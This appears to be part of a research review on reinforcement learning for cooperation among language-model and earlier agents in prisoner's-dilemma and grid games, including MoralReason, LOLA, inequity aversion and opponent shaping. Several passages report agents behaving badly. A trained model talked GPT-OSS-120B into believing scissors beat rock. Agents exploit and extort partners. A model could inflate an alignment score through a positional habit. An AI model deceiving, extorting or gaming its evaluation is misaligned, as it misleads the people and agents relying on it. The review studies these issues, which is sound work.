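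In *MoralReason* (AAAI 2026), An and Du trained on moral problems in ordinary language instead of games. They used 680 short scenarios from an existing collection. Each offers two actions, and human annotators had disagreed about which was better. For each scenario, An and Du had Claude Sonnet 4 reason as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do. They treated the action Claude chose under each framework as the correct answer for that framework.

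An and Du then trained Qwen3 4B with GRPO. The reward had several parts, covering the chosen action and whether the written reasoning followed the framework. Rewarding the reasoning was meant to keep the model from just memorizing answers and make it learn a way of thinking that also applies to new cases. They tested the model on unseen scenarios, with only a minimal instruction in the prompt.

They measure success with an alignment score. For each framework f, a raw score s_f gives the share of the actions labelled as right by f that the model chooses. The three raw scores then go through a softmax:

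score_f = exp(s_f/τ) / Σ exp(s_g/τ), summed over all three frameworks g.

On the unseen scenarios, the score rose by 0.757 for utilitarian training and by 0.450 for deontological training. Since no score can exceed 1, the utilitarian score must have started below 0.25 and ended above 0.75.

These gains are in softmax scores, not percentages of scenarios, and the softmax can make them look larger than the change in behaviour. With τ = 1, even a model that always follows one framework would score at most 0.58. An and Du must therefore have used a much smaller τ, which magnifies small differences between the raw scores.

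Another problem is that the labels are unbalanced. In the test scenarios, the first action is the right one for a utilitarian 58.5% of the time, for a deontologist 74.7% and for a virtue ethicist 71.5%. A model could exploit this without reading the scenario. The table gives the scores of a model that always chooses the same position, calculated from these shares with τ = 0.1 as an illustrative value.

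| Habit | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the first action | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Always choose the second action | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

A model that always chose the second action would score as strongly utilitarian, although it would choose the utilitarian action in only about 41% of scenarios. The score alone can't rule out that Qwen learned this habit unless the order of the actions varies, though the reward for reasoning makes it less likely. The share of scenarios in which the model chose the utilitarian action would be easier to interpret, especially where the frameworks disagree.

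The unseen scenarios also come from the same collection as the training ones and have the same format, with two actions and a single choice. Transfer between them is broader than transfer between payoff tables, but no one in these scenarios responds to what the model does. A model that reasons well about whether to break a promise might still exploit a partner over ten rounds. The post-training comparisons suggest that this is a serious possibility, because models that cooperated more in single decisions often cooperated less in repeated ones. An and Du's trained models could easily be run in a repeated dilemma, and the agents trained on dilemmas could easily be tested on the 680 scenarios.

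## Comparison with deep reinforcement learning without language models

Most of the methods in the language-model studies come from earlier work on agents trained from scratch on the game alone. These agents are lookup tables or small neural networks that start out playing roughly at random. Because they take little compute to train, researchers have run them in a wider range of games and often with more random seeds, so their results are a useful check on the language-model findings.

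### Selfish training

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run return of each move in each situation and comes to favour the move with the highest estimate. All their learners learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat (TFT), but they all struggled against a second learner because the partner's play kept changing. The agents that did best saw a longer history, stored their estimates in a lookup table instead of a recurrent neural network, and kept trying out moves for longer. Piche and colleagues cite this study as evidence that small networks end up always defecting, but its abstract reports only difficulties of varying degree.

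Language models follow the same pattern. A selfish model learned to cooperate with a fixed partner that roughly played tit-for-tat, while pairs of selfish models learned to defect.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster and colleagues found the same failure with policy gradients. Each agent was a set of five probabilities of cooperating, and the payoffs were −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Over 50 runs, selfish learners averaged −1.98 a round. Noisy estimates can't explain the defection, because the researchers calculated every update exactly instead of estimating it from sampled matches. Impatience can't explain it either, because the discount factor of 0.96 made cooperation with a reciprocating partner clearly worthwhile. A strategy drawn at random is, on average, no more likely to cooperate after a cooperation than after a defection,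 so from the first update its partner gains by defecting. Language models usually start out more cooperative, but they reached the same result.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) report less uniform results in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They built two grid games in which cooperating is a way of behaving over many steps instead of a single labelled move. The agents were small Q-learning networks that saw part of the grid as an image and received only their own score as reward.

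In Gathering, two players collect apples worth one point each, and the apples grow back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and a rival hit twice leaves the game for a while. Firing earns no points, but removing the rival leaves all the apples to the player who fired. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired much less if apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both score if both are near when one catches it. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when a wolf could share in a capture from further away.

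Selfish training therefore doesn't always produce conflict, even in games that can be social dilemmas. The language-model studies cannot show this, because their dividing games always reward greedy claims and none of the studies varied how scarce the items were.

Giving more weight to later rounds makes cooperation more attractive in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), but in both of Leibo and colleagues' grid games, agents that gave more weight to the future defected more. For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the delayed reward for removing a rival, which comes from collecting apples in the rival's absence. In the games used to train language models, greedy behavior brings an immediate gain and a later loss. An agent that could lock a competitor out of a market would face a situation closer to the one in Gathering.

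Network size also mattered. Larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, but more cooperative in Wolfpack, where hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues' game with hidden hands and coins, looks more like Wolfpack. To cooperate, the players must exchange information and work out who holds the winning hand, whereas a greedy player only has to claim ten coins every time. That may be why some models became greedy without first going through a cooperative phase. But lying convincingly is harder than either, and a more capable model might learn to do it. So whether larger language models would be more cooperative may depend on the game.

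Leibo and colleagues also give a way to check what kind of dilemma a complicated game is. They paired agents trained to be peaceful with agents trained to be aggressive and used the average scores as a payoff table. Greed is how much more an agent scores by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with it, and fear is how much less it scores when exploited than under mutual defection. The same calculation for Trust-and-Split, with agents trained on the joint score as cooperators and agents trained on their own score as defectors, gives a greed of 50.6 − 49.9 = 0.7 points and a fear of 27.5 − 17.5 = 10 points. Under the rules of the game, both should be 2.5 points. For these trained agents, the main reason to defect is the risk of being exploited.

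### Fairness rewards

Giving agents a reward for something other than their own score also predates language models. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a formula from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. In a group of N players, player i receives

r_i − α/(N−1) · Σ_j max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ_j max(r_i − r_j, 0),

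where r_i is its own payoff and each sum runs over the other players. The α term is a penalty for earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy. The β term is a penalty for earning more, which they compare to guilt. Since players on a grid score at different moments, the formula compares running totals in which older rewards fade.

The experiments used groups of five players in two grid games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. In both games, a player can give up one point to take 50 points from another player.

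Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents achieved a high total score, with two of them cleaning regularly, but envy didn't help. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent was enough to keep the orchard alive because it fined players who picked too much. However, the fines wasted a large part of what the group gained.

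These rewards seem to work because they arrive early. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared. The signal normally reaches the agent soon after the greedy act, long before the orchard is bare, so the agent doesn't have to connect its action with a distant consequence. Hughes and colleagues call it an "early warning system". The moral rewards that Tennant and colleagues gave to language models have the same advantage, since the penalty for defecting against a cooperator arrives in the same round.

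None of the language-model studies discussed here used this formula, but its effect in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to calculate. With the payoffs used by Tennant and colleagues and a guilt weight of β = 0.5, exploiting a cooperator is worth 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 points for cooperating. Defecting against a defector is still worth more than cooperating (1 point instead of 0). This turns the game into a Stag Hunt, in which a player should cooperate only if its partner is more than 50% likely to do so. Adding envy of the same weight raises this threshold to 75%, because it lowers the payoff for being exploited. Pairs of selfish language models usually failed to cooperate in the Stag Hunt, so a fairness reward might work only for models whose initial probability of cooperating is well above the threshold.

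Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are quite exploitable. Cooperation in Cleanup needed a group made up of guilty agents, since a selfish member can eat apples while the others clean. Language-model agents trained on the joint score were exploitable too. They cooperated almost perfectly with each other but lost heavily to selfish agents.

One problem with joint rewards found in earlier work has not appeared in language models. When a group shares one score, an agent gets credit for what the others do and may learn to do little itself. Hughes and colleagues say that this "lazy agent" problem makes training on the group's score ineffective and gets worse as groups grow. Piche and colleagues' agents did well with a joint reward, but they played in pairs, and neither player could leave work to the other.

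### LOLA and its cost

Instead of treating the opponent as fixed, a LOLA agent improves its return against the opponent as it will be after one more selfish update. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two players' parameters, V₁ and V₂ for their expected returns, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ for the derivatives with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The LOLA update is

δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₁∇₂V₂)(∇₂V₁),

where δ and η are the step sizes of the agent and of the opponent's expected update. The first part is the ordinary policy gradient. In the second part, ∇₂V₁ is how much the agent gains when the opponent's parameters change, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how the agent's parameters affect the direction in which the opponent will learn.

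The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma show what this adds. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q in every round of a long match. The agent cooperates more often after a cooperation than after a defection, and r is the difference between these two probabilities. Each time the opponent cooperates, it loses one point and gets back 3r, so its incentive to cooperate is 3r − 1. Ignoring discounting, the two parts of the update push r in opposite directions:

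- The ordinary gradient for r is −q. Raising r means rewarding cooperation more often, and each reward costs the agent a point.
- The opponent's cooperation is worth 3 − r to the agent, and raising r strengthens the opponent's incentive to cooperate three times as fast as r itself grows. The LOLA term is therefore η × 3 × (3 − r).

With r and q both at 0.5, the ordinary gradient is −0.5, so naive training would make the agent less responsive. LOLA adds a term of 7.5η, which makes the agent more responsive if η is above about 0.07.

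The matrix ∇₁∇₂V₂ has one row for each of the agent's parameters and one column for each of the opponent's, so Piche and colleagues describe LOLA's complexity as quadratic. Two strategies of five probabilities each give a matrix with 25 entries, while two adapters of seven million parameters each, roughly the size Piche and colleagues train, would give one with 49 trillion entries.

Foerster and colleagues, however, say that their method scales to large numbers of parameters, and the formula may explain how both claims can be right. The update needs only the product of the matrix with ∇₂V₁. With sampled matches, the estimate of the matrix is a sum of products of two vectors, one for each player. Multiplying the opponent's vector by ∇₂V₁ first gives a single number, which scales the agent's vector. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of parameters, without storing the matrix.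 None of the language-model studies here tried this.

LOLA would still be hard to use on a language model. Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that its second-order estimates are very noisy and that it accounts only for the opponent's next update. It also needs the opponent's parameters, and it works less well when it has to estimate them. Foerster and colleagues showed this in Coins, a grid game in which a player loses two points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. Naive learners took coins of either colour indiscriminately. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time when they could see each other's parameters, and about 60% of the time when they had to estimate them from the opponent's moves. For a language model, making this estimate would mean training a second language model to imitate the opponent.

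Foerster and colleagues also tested whether a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, could exploit a LOLA agent. The table gives average scores per round in the IPD.

| Pair | Score of the agent named first | Score of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner, naive learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA, naive learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA, LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA, LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |

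A naive learner gains by switching to LOLA regardless of which method the other player uses, and the second-order agent gains nothing from its extra sophistication. This is encouraging, but the test covers only gradient-based learners.

LOLA is also inconsistent when both players use it, because each assumes that the other is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. As a result, LOLA's extra term can push players away from a stable fixed point, a pair of strategies at which ordinary learning would stay. Duque and colleagues designed Advantage Alignment so that its extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, which avoids a closely related problem.

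The table also shows how severe the language-model results on shaping are. LOLA earned more than its naive opponent, but the opponent did better than it would have against another naive learner. Compared with the same baseline, the naive language model that played against ShapeLLM's shaper did much worse.

### Shaping without second derivatives

M-FOS treats a whole match as a single step in a larger game. The state is the set of all players' parameters, an action is a strategy for the next match, and the reward is the match's result. Between matches, the other players update as they normally do. M-FOS therefore needs neither the opponent's learning rule nor any derivative of it, and it can plan beyond the next update. According to Garcia Segura and colleagues, M-FOS did better in the IPD than agents based on LOLA.

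Choosing a strategy is easy when it consists of five probabilities, but hard when it depends on a language model's billions of weights. SHAPER and ShapeLLM avoid this step by having a single agent play every match and remember earlier ones.

The main finding from opponent shaping without language models is that a shaper can exploit a naive learner, and this also holds for language-model agents. Whether two language-model shapers would cooperate with each other, as M-FOS agents do, has not been tested.

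Piche and colleagues note that Advantage Alignment had already worked on games with image inputs, hidden information and continuous actions before anyone applied it to language models. Duque and colleagues' hardest test was a seven-player game like Harvest, in which five copies of the trained agent shared the orchard with two agents that exploited it. The copies kept more apple bushes alive, for longer, than agents trained with PPO on their own score or on the joint score.

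Language models reproduce the basic result, cooperation that a selfish learner can't easily exploit, but so far only with two players.

### Varied co-players

Selfish training led to cooperation when Weis and colleagues gave their agents varied opponents. The agents are small recurrent networks with 128 hidden units. They play a 100-round iterated prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1.

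They used two learning methods, A2C and Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A2C is a standard policy-gradient method with a value function. PPI trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. The agent then uses this network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and shifts its play towards the moves that do better in the simulations.

To find out why training against varied opponents produces cooperation, Weis and colleagues separated the process into stages:

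1. **Adaptation.** They trained an agent only against strategies with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. No single reply suits all of these, so the agent learned to work out from the opening rounds what it was facing and to move to the best reply within the match.
2. **Extortion.** They froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it by making cooperation pay just slightly better than defection. With A2C, the new agent earned about 1.25 a round, more than the 1 point for mutual cooperation. Given the payoffs, its victim can have earned at most 0.5.
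3. **Mutual extortion.** They then trained two extortionists against each other. Each still adapted within a match, so each pushed the other towards cooperating more. The updates to the weights reinforced this shift, and the pair moved towards full cooperation.

In the full experiment, agents play against both random strategies and other learners. Partway through training, they try to extort each other at the start of a match and then become more cooperative, while mostly defecting against random strategies that do not reciprocate.

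The third stage is the least reliable. Pairs of PPI extortionists settled on cooperation, but with some random seeds, pairs of A2C extortionists returned to mutual defection later in training. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. With the mixed opponents, both methods reached cooperation across ten seeds.

None of these agents had any experience of language. The PPI networks had a form of pretraining, on 200,000 simulated IPD matches between random strategies. Weis and colleagues reinitialize the network's weights in each phase of training but keep all earlier matches in the data, so these initial matches still make up about a quarter of it at the end. They report no pretraining for A2C. Since A2C also learned to cooperate, pretraining on varied play can't be essential, though it may make the result more stable.

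These agents may have cooperated because their opponents were varied. By contrast, selfish language models became greedy in Piche and colleagues' ablation, even when they played against past versions of themselves.

The random strategies are not generous, though. A calculation from the payoffs and the five random probabilities shows that, in a long match, always cooperating earns more than always defecting against only about 7% of these opponents. They must be useful because they vary, since an agent that ignores what its opponent does will miss the ones worth cooperating with and the ones that reward something between constant cooperation and constant defection.

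The length of the matches may matter as much. An agent needs several rounds to find out how an opponent responds, and some of them will go badly. Five such rounds would be 5% of a 100-round match but half of a ten-round match, the length Piche and colleagues used. Over ten rounds, an agent may do better with a single fixed reply, which for most opponents is defection. Language models might need fewer rounds because they can already pick up patterns from a prompt, but a model can react to a record without finding the best reply to it. Several of the untrained models described earlier became less cooperative with longer records, even when they played against copies of themselves.

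The test suggested earlier, training a language model on its own payoff against random strategies, should therefore include both ten-round and 100-round matches. If only the longer matches led to cooperation, the ablation by Piche and colleagues would provide little evidence on whether varied opponents help. If neither length did, the difference would have to come from something about language models.

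### What changes with a language model

Language models probably need so little experience because they can read the rules, whereas a small network has to learn what its moves do. Garcia Segura and colleagues' models learned to defect within 300 rounds of training on five parallel games, which is at most 150,000 rounds of the IPD under their settings. The matches in the PPI networks' pretraining alone total 20 million rounds.

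Pretraining makes results harder to interpret. If a small, randomly initialized network plays tit-for-tat after training, the training must have produced that strategy. A language model may have encountered tit-for-tat in pretraining, or may already have been cooperative before reinforcement learning began.

Renaming the moves made no difference to the small networks in earlier work, which chose between numbered outputs, but it can affect a language model's initial play and whether what it learns carries over. Language also gives agents new ways to cheat. The agents in Gathering could act against each other only by aiming a beam, whereas the model trained against GPT-OSS-120B persuaded it that scissors beat rock. Opponent-shaping methods that work on moves alone have not had to deal with this kind of persuasion, and Trust-and-Split is so far the only game in this report that tests such a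 method with free conversation.

The cost of training limits how many runs researchers can do, and so how much they can learn from each experiment. Foerster and colleagues did 50 runs of the IPD, Piche and colleagues did eight for each game, and Garcia Segura and colleagues mostly did five. If two of eight runs fail, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 3% to 65%. If 12 of 50 fail, it is about 13% to 38%. The wider range is much less useful to a company deciding whether to rely on a training method.

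The games used to train language models are also much smaller. Apart from some early work with public goods games, the studies discussed here train language models in two-player games, and none uses a map. Some findings from earlier deep reinforcement learning can't appear in such games. With two players, nobody can specialise in cleaning while others harvest, and retaliation can't hurt a bystander. In the matrix games, cooperating is also a single move, so a model only has to learn whether to cooperate, not how.

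Training language models in the old games unchanged would take a lot of computing time. A match of Harvest has five players and lasts 1,000 steps, so a model that wrote one answer per step for each player would write 5,000 answers, compared with 20 in a ten-round IPD match. If computing time grew in proportion, the six hours that Piche and colleagues need for an IPD run would become about two months. A turn-based version with four or five players and a few dozen decisions would take far less time, and it could still show whether trained language models can share out work and punish one cheat without punishing the whole group.
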